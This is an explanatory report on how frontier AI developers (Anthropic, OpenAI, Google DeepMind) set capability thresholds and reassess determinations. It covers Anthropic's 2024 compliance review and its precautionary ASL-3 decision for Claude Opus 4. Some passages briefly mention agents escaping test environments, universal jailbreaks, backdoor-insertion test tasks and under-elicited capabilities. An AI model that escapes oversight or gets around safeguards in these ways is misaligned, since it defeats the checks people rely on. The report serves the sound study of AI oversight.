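# Formal reassessments under frontier AI developers' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

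## How frontier safety policies set thresholds and call for reassessment

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for its own most advanced models. The rules link dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, to the safeguards the developer must have ready before it releases a model with that capability or, in the most serious cases, before it continues developing one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024.

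The companies wrote these policies as voluntary commitments, and lawmakers then borrowed from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that build on such frameworks.

Under each policy, the developer determines for each model whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards suffice. These determinations can go out of date even if the model stays the same, as users find better ways to prompt it, programmers connect it to new tools, and attackers learn to get around its safeguards. The policies therefore include provisions, some precise and some very loose, for revisiting determinations.

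### From a threat to a determination

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the steps that the policies share. The developer identifies a risk, sets a capability threshold, tests its models against the threshold and adds safeguards once a model reaches it.

Frontier safety policies base their thresholds on threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and at which step an AI model would make the difference. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The route to harm must also be plausible, measurable, and not already possible with the tools of 2021, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025,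 three areas met these criteria, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
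| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, and it committed to halting further development at that level until it had. It wrote at the time that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

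These thresholds describe a model's abilities in words. Developers could instead use the amount of computation that goes into training, which is easier to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that more computation does not always mean more risk. They could also estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, which would be the most direct measure, but such estimates are hard to make reliably. Capability thresholds, the most common kind for cyber risk, fall between these two. They use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which leave the developer to judge how much help to an attacker is too much.

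OpenAI then tests the model. Its biology questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the company tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available software around it. Developers use the term elicitation for the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that bring out a model's best performance. For the automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the capability. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, check how well the automated scores reflect the model's capability.

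The results go into a Capabilities Report. Deciding whether the model is over the threshold also involves "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no single score is decisive. If the model is over the threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out each route to harm, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works and the remaining risk.

Anthropic's policy used the same chain under different names. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are graded sets of safeguards. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up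 a trained model. Version 3.0 replaced this structure in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has applied since July 2026 and devotes a long chapter to Risk Reports, the company's periodic published assessments of the risk from all its models. The 2024 text is still worth studying because its rules for reopening a determination are unusually exact.

### What reopens a determination

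The simplest trigger for reassessment is time. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to fully reassess a model once six months' worth of finetuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last assessment. The policy used calendar months because Anthropic had no way to measure the improvements themselves. Anthropic also had to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Its first policy had also set testing intervals, which the company revisited in its 2024 review of its own compliance. Risk Reports, such as Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), now provide periodic reviews of the whole range of models.

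Anthropic's 2024 policy also required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model to be fully assessed. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as raw computation, so a model trained with twice the computation and algorithms twice as efficient would meet the threshold. Anthropic then aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

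Developers can miss a jump in capability if they track only compute. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it did not use "responsible scaling" in its policy's name because capability can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for instance through a better algorithm. Its 2025 framework accordingly applies to a minor update or a distilled model (a smaller model that learns from a larger one) if the gain in capability is unexpectedly large. Google DeepMind addresses the same sort of change with alert thresholds, which are test results set below the real threshold as an early warning.

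New evidence and incidents are much harder to write rules for, since nobody knows in advance what they will look like. Someone outside the company may publish a reliable way to bypass a model's refusals. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may break out of its developer's test environment. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers such cases in one sentence. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying announcement, refers to "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges".

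Neither sentence sets a deadline or requires OpenAI to withdraw a model while it investigates, and both concern safeguards. The framework has weaker provisions for rechecking a finding that a model is below a threshold. It covers new and updated deployments, including cases where changed conditions leave the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable", but it sets no date for retesting an unchanged model. OpenAI does accept that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and it commits to reassessing its evaluations as techniques improve. Anthropic's preliminary checks under the 2024 policy covered existing models as well as new ones, at least "as needed".

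Some reassessments fit none of these kinds. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, find that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. A developer can also base a determination on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic judged that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

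### The burden of proof

Test results often show neither that a model is clearly safe nor that it is clearly dangerous. The outcome then depends on whether the developer treats the model as over the threshold only once evidence shows that it is, or until evidence shows that it is not.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 400 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, after setting the threshold at 80 per cent. The model scores 72 per cent. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true figure is probably between 68 and 76. The developer also knows that better prompting and tools added 6 points to its previous model's score in the months after release.

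If stronger safeguards are required only when there is proof of danger, the developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards, because its score of 72 is below the threshold of 80. If the developer instead needs proof of safety, it has to take the top of the score's range, 76, and add the 6 points that outsiders may still find, for a total of 82. It then cannot rule out that the model reaches the threshold, so it must apply the stronger safeguards before release. A much longer test could reverse that result. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error would fall to about 1.6 points, and the same score of 72 would give a total of 79.6, just under the threshold.

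Half a year later someone builds better tools, and the same model scores 85 per cent, with a range of roughly 81 to 89. It is now over the threshold under either rule. A developer that had waited for proof of danger must reverse its determination, after customers have used the model for six months with ordinary safeguards. For a developer that had asked for proof of safety, the result only confirms what it had assumed. But if the model had scored 74 per cent with the new tools, the second developer would have spent those months turning away legitimate biologists to guard against an ability the model did not have.

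Anthropic wrote the stricter rule into its 2024 policy. To stay at ASL-2, the lower level, it had to make the case that it had mapped the likely threats, that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that its elicitation matched what a realistic attacker could manage. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. If it could not do this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and also check that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that it might be unable to rule out the risk to its satisfaction for a substantial period, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

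OpenAI's 2025 framework has no equivalent clause. When a model stays under the indicative scores on automated tests, the company's advisers may conclude that it is below High, and otherwise they use their judgement. In practice, though, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about its legal obligations. The same document contains a plausible reason why this keeps happening. Some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not show that it is above. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer use those tests as evidence that it is below the threshold, and has nothing yet to replace them.

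Such a decision is a precautionary designation and carries less information than it may seem to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It did not state that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, after further evaluations.

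### Who decides

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the Capability Report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and those two made the determination. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The policy gave neither body a vote at that stage. In version 3.2 of the policy, dated April 2026, Anthropic expanded the Trust's role by authorising it to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

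OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of senior staff from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review what leadership has done and request information, and the board may reverse a decision. For sudden risks, the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership through a fast-track process.

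Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, approval rests with the company's internal governance bodies, and no single named officer is in charge. So at all three companies, the people who would have to reopen a determination belong to the organisation that made it.

### What counts as a formal reassessment

In the rest of this report, a formal reassessment is a public, dated statement in which a developer revisits or escalates a determination under a named policy. A published finding that the company failed to follow its policy also counts, because it casts doubt on determinations that relied on the procedure. Any kind of document can qualify, including Anthropic's November filing, whose first readers were investors.

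Routine test results do not count as reassessments. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes its tests and the developer's conclusions, and in most cases the card contains a first determination rather than a review of an earlier one. Delays do not count either, even when the company explains them, and unexplained delays give outsiders even less information. A news report of 30 November 2026, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, describes how Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the protection of model weights and its alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the step precautionary and denied that any incident had prompted it. The delay was a notable safety decision, but the report mentions no earlier determination that Anthropic revisited.

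Revising a policy is also different from reassessing a model, because new rules need not change any particular model's standing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began such a revision of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The definition inevitably undercounts reassessments, because the public record omits cases where a developer retests a released model and changes its conclusion without telling anyone.

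Other developers have similar policies. The Frontier Model Forum compares the cyber thresholds of its members, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's threshold concerns models that would materially help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and Microsoft grades its models from low to critical. The comparison leaves out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Because it covers thresholds and not the decisions companies later made under them, it doesn't show whether any of these four companies has published a formal reassessment.

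Developers now have legal duties as well as voluntary policies, although OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and its Frontier Governance Framework as an application of it to specific laws. For models under the EU's AI Act, whose Code of Practice spells out the duties, OpenAI commits to updating its published risk assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". It will also decide every six months whether the assessments of its most capable models need an update. Under both the Code and California's SB 53, it will reassess the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months.

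## Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also disclosed that Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the old policy and found a few cases where it had not fully complied. A supplementary page described four such cases and outlined the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic would first apply in May 2025.

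Anthropic called this its first review, and it was probably the first by any frontier developer. OpenAI's policy was ten months old at the time and Google DeepMind's was five, and neither company appears to have published a similar finding earlier.

Anthropic had relied on these tests to determine that every Claude model could stay at ASL-2. It left that determination in place, reported no change to any released model, and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Critics were less sure. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) appeared the same day, and Anthropic employees replied in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

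### The 2023 testing rules and the 6x buffer

Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test its models for ASL-3 capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also had to test them every three months, to catch improvements in finetuning and tools.

Because a model can become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger a warning at a capability level slightly below the one it was worried about. It aimed for a gap of 6x in effective compute, which it called the safety buffer.

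Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, the tests give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, sees no warning and does not test again until 396, four times as much. The tests then give a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching 600 while staff finish their tests. With a 3x buffer, the warnings would start at 200 units. A model tested at 199 would give no warning and would not be tested again until 796, well past the danger point.

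The gap between tests can use up a factor of 4 from the 6x margin, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including any ability the testers fail to bring out.

The policy required Anthropic to pause training and analyse the risk if a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 security measures were not ready. If Anthropic discovered that it had under-elicited a deployed model that could in fact pass the tests, it had to stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it would rarely have to withdraw a model.

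### Three days late

Anthropic completed its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It explained that its teams had used the time to refine their elicitation, which made the tests better.

Three days could hardly have changed a determination. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training increase its effective compute by a factor of about 3 each year. At a steady rate, that is less than 1 per cent in three days. Over three months it is a factor of about 1.3, which is still within the factor of 1.5 that the buffer allows.

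But this is also the only one of the four shortfalls that Anthropic could state as a number. Anyone who has the dates can check whether a developer kept a calendar rule, without judging how dangerous the model is. However, the 2023 text was unclear about when the interval ended. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* read it as requiring each round of testing to finish within three months of the end of the last, which is awkward for a developer that does not know how long thorough tests will take. The participant presumed that this had caused the delay.

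Anthropic responded by clarifying the interval and extending it to six months. Version 2.0 also allows a month or so for finishing an assessment, so two completed assessments may be seven months apart. By the same informal estimate, six months of improvements amount to a factor of about 1.7, more than the old buffer would have left room for. The comparison is rough, because improvements come in jumps and Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in the same revision. Still, it suggests that the longer interval had a real drawback, whereas the three days did not.

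### New autonomy tasks under an old policy

The 2023 policy included a test of autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads across poorly secured machines, and another was to finetune an open-source language model to insert a backdoor. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five.

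In its most recent tests, Anthropic used different tasks without first amending the policy. The policy's text gives some support to both sides on whether this was allowed. Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders and written that they would "almost certainly change substantially". But it had also named slight changes to the set of evaluations as an example of a policy update, and updates needed board approval and had to appear in the document before taking effect. In its review, Anthropic conceded only that readers could interpret an ambiguity as requiring an update. It argued that the new tasks were a stronger test of the same two-to-eight-hour standard.

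The switch could have changed a determination if the new tasks were harder than intended, because a capable model could then have stayed under the threshold. Anthropic's account of the review does not compare the two sets of tasks, so outsiders cannot easily assess its claim that the new set was more accurate.

Stein-Perlman had earlier made a more serious accusation. He thought that passing half of the tasks was the ASL-3 threshold itself, and that Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus had wrongly treated it as a "yellow line", an early warning set below the threshold. He withdrew the accusation after another participant read the text and concluded that the 50 per cent mark applied to a kind of task, not to those five in particular. He had never claimed that the model crossed the line. Still, an attentive outsider had misread one of the policy's few numerical commitments, which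 suggests the document was hard to enforce.

In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance. It also added a rule that where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the text in the next update.

### Weak elicitation

Anthropic had committed in 2023 to testing models with something close to its best elicitation techniques, but some of its tests lacked two basic ones. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers a question several times and the testers keep the best answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic said that it had disclosed these gaps in its internal Capability Report and that it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In response, it began tracking such gaps systematically.

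This shortfall could have changed a determination, because poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In the invented example, suppose weak prompting makes a model perform like one with half its effective compute. The tests then give no warning until 200 units instead of 100. This shrinks the buffer from 6x to 3x, which is small enough for a model to pass 600 units between two tests.

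Stein-Perlman did not believe that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. He quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) quoted a forecast from the same report. Anthropic's teams estimated that, with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining, the model's chance of passing the yellow line was roughly 30 per cent for autonomy, 30 per cent for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 per cent for cyber.

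An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates cautioned against placing much confidence in them, partly because the yellow lines were likely to change before the next round. The employee also thought it reasonable to continue regardless of the estimate, since the yellow lines were already below the dangerous level. That argument depends on an adequate buffer between the two, and another of the four shortfalls concerned that buffer.

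In the October discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team restated the company's position in a way that seems to contradict the official wording. The team member wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Stein-Perlman agreed with that conclusion. This argument is probably the best available defence of the "minimal risk" claim, and it is plausible, but it depends on how far the models were from the thresholds, which Anthropic had measured at least partly with the deficient tests.

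### A buffer that Anthropic could not measure

In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer. Establishing it would require showing that a model just under the warning level would still be safe with six times the effective compute. Anthropic said its techniques could not support such predictions confidently, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

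A missing buffer could also have led to a wrong determination. If the real gap in that domain was 2x, the warnings in the example would start at 300 units, and a model that Anthropic tested at 299 could reach 1,196 before the next test. Weak elicitation in the same domain would increase the risk, and Anthropic didn't say whether both problems affected the same domain. The argument that capabilities improve smoothly is reasonable for the models of 2024, but the buffer would matter most if capabilities jumped, as OpenAI had warned in 2023 that they could.

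In response, Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with the informal forecasts that version 2.0 requires. It wrote that a precise buffer remained "an aspirational goal" but that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to support one.

### Looser rules or better tests

For three of the four shortfalls, Anthropic relaxed or removed the rule it had failed to follow. For the fourth, elicitation, it kept the requirement and promised to follow it more closely. The company concluded in its announcement that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

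SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected to the flexibility. A member of its staff, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The main example was the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy, which was a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks in 2023 and became, in 2024, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerate AI progress. SaferAI feared that Anthropic could shift such a threshold as its models improved, especially under competitive pressure, and had expected the policy to become more specific over time.

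The example compares two thresholds that do not quite correspond, because Anthropic had added the research threshold and turned the old autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", a level that leads to further testing but does not automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Stein-Perlman accepted that the new policy was vaguer but doubted that the old one had been precise, since the tasks behind the 50 per cent figure were only illustrations. Another participant found the new text more specific on the points that mattered, such as which attackers the security measures must stop. SaferAI's point holds in a narrower form, because the checkpoint still refers to tasks of two to eight hours but no longer has a pass mark.

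Anthropic defended the changes by saying that the three-month schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over making them more comprehensive and improving the methods. It also argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or give false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The missing elicitation techniques lend some support to the claim that the schedule hurt test quality, as a team short of time might well skip them.

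Anthropic could have dealt with the late tests by defining when the interval starts and ends, without also doubling it. Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but he was concerned about later models, which would be closer to the thresholds and improving faster. He wanted the final versions of those models tested before release, though he admitted that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests. He also disliked the word "routinely" in the new rule on preliminary checks and would have preferred a simple commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already included that commitment.

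### The developer as its own auditor

Anthropic wrote the rules, ran the tests, reviewed its own compliance and judged the consequences. Under the 2023 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reported any deficiencies to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had held that post for the previous year while also serving as chief technology officer. On the day Anthropic published the review, it announced that another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, would succeed him. Anthropic's account mentions no outside reviewer and does not identify who carried out the review.

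Version 2.0 added a third-party review, which Anthropic would commission about once a year to assess whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic noted that nobody had yet done this for a policy of this type. The review would cover procedure, not "substantive outcomes". It would easily catch a test that finished three days late, but it would be less suited to finding that a model was closer to a threshold than the tests had indicated, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

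Stein-Perlman wanted strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied in the discussion that no outside organisation could yet perform such an audit. A participant from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagreed. METR had limited capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice, but the participant thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint. Less demanding arrangements were also possible, such as placing a METR employee inside a company to observe how it followed its own process.

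## Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, like every Claude model before it. Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, although the company had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes this as "a precautionary, provisional action".

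Anthropic was assessing whether Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls CBRN-3. The policy compares what people with a basic scientific education could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. In both cases, they have funding and up to a year but start without specialist knowledge.

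Version 2.2 kept the burden of proof from the 2024 text. In its announcement, Anthropic said models need stronger safeguards if they reach any of the thresholds, or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". For Opus 4, Anthropic relied on the second condition.

The announcement also describes the policy as allowing Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs, although the policy's text required Anthropic to do so. Both descriptions partly fit the events, because Anthropic first chose ASL-3 for its next model and then found that it could not have justified ASL-2.

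### Preparing for the next model

Anthropic released the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at ASL-2 in February 2025. Its system card reported better performance in every risk domain and some uplift in trials where people attempted stand-ins for weapons tasks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report Anthropic released with Opus 4, states that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet sufficiently far below the threshold but expected future models to approach or cross it soon.

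After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next frontier model with stronger safeguards even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before they were required, and expected the first version to need many corrections. Before releasing Opus 4, it worked with HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to let outside testers attack the new safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

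The first trigger was a forecast, and the test results for Opus 4 came later. Under the policy, if Anthropic finds that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready, it must find interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If it can't, it must withdraw the model. Because the safeguards were already built, Anthropic could accept an unclear test result with much less disruption, and probably had less reason to interpret it favourably.

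### The weapons-acquisition trial

Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 were rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but can't show that it is above the threshold. Rule-in tests, which are harder, are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

The most informative test was a trial with human participants. Anthropic has explained that a biology quiz cannot show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, or how much it adds to what people can already find on the internet. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

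Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited them through two contractors and put them in groups of eight to ten. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

The control group averaged 25 per cent. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, which Anthropic reported as uplifts of 1.70× and 2.53×. Under the same updated grading, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53×. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

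Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This was the clearest obstacle to keeping Opus 4 at ASL-2.

The judgement was reasonable given how imprecise the trial was. The control group scored 25 per cent, so the 2.8× line was a score of 70. The Opus 4 group scored 63, give or take 13 points, so its true score could easily have been above the line. The Sonnet 4 group scored 42, give or take 11, well below the line. But the control group's score also had a margin of 13 points, and if its true average was 15 per cent, Sonnet 4's uplift would be 2.8× too.

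The trial also had little power to show that a model was over the threshold. Even a perfect score of 100 per cent would have been only four times the control group's 25, so no model could have reached the 5× line. Anthropic's alternative line was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two average scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker stand-in for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. It used similar lines anyway, to be conservative about ruling ASL-3 out.

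### Red-teaming, virology and knowledge tests

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models in long conversations. They reported whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, with no set pass mark. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 at certain steps toward a weapon, and some improvement in Sonnet 4 but not enough to matter. Both models still made errors that would have caused many would-be attackers to fail.

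In two further tests, the model worked as an agent on tasks related to acquiring a pathogen, including designing the workflow and laboratory protocols. Anthropic had set numerical thresholds for both tests and for a set of questions about biological weapons.

| Test | Lines set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
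| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 scored above the level meant to indicate ASL-3 capability on the first virology task. Anthropic could have presented this as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but wrote only that the results on both tasks increased its level of concern. One score out of many may not justify a firmer conclusion, especially since that score was the best of five attempts. Still, the evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was somewhat stronger than "cannot rule out" suggests.

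Sonnet 4's scores on the same two tasks were in the middle zone, which under Anthropic's own rules required additional evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that the model remained below the upper line. But to stay at ASL-2, a model has to be shown to be below the threshold, and these tasks did not show that. The case for Sonnet 4 therefore depended more on the expert red-teaming and the human trial, and the trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic planned further testing and did not expect it to change the determination.

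The knowledge tests gave mixed results. On the 33 weapons questions, both new models did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because of its human grading. All the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat the expert average of 22.1 per cent on a virology test with images. Opus 4 reached human level on three of four public tests of laboratory biology but fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA manufacturers' screening.

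A test that every recent model passes can't help rule out dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk have saturated rapidly, with models clearly outperforming experts. Anthropic therefore had to rely on slower tests with people and agents, which had small samples and took judgement to interpret.

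The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published evidence for the decision was almost entirely about biological weapons. Anthropic prioritised biology and ran no specific tests of its own for chemical weapons, drawing instead on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, both government bodies. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results with the company.

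### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic also had to rule out the ASL-4 weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns much more capable users. A model reaches it if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists come close to matching the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme.

Anthropic's main argument was that Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at this sort of work. On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and the older model 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the threshold for concern. On the other two, many answers scored above it, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes score highly by looking up published results. One outside expert spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help with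 new weapon designs and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is decent evidence that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4, but it is less exact than the evidence on CBRN-3. Neither the engineering questions nor the expert's review had a fixed threshold, and Anthropic did not treat the questions as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4. Anthropic described its work on these threats as preliminary.

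Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the report on the assessment, and a separate internal team criticised it. The report covered earlier versions of each model from different points in training, because some did better than others in particular areas. As under the 2024 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. The two government institutes tested Opus 4 before release, but neither had to approve the decision.

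Anthropic's public comments were more alarming than its formal finding. Jared Kaplan, named the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, told *TIME* that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The AI newsletter Obsolete quotes the interview in its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

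### What Anthropic switched on

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

The deployment measures focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period, so a single leaked fact would matter much less. The measures do not aim to keep commonly available facts secret.

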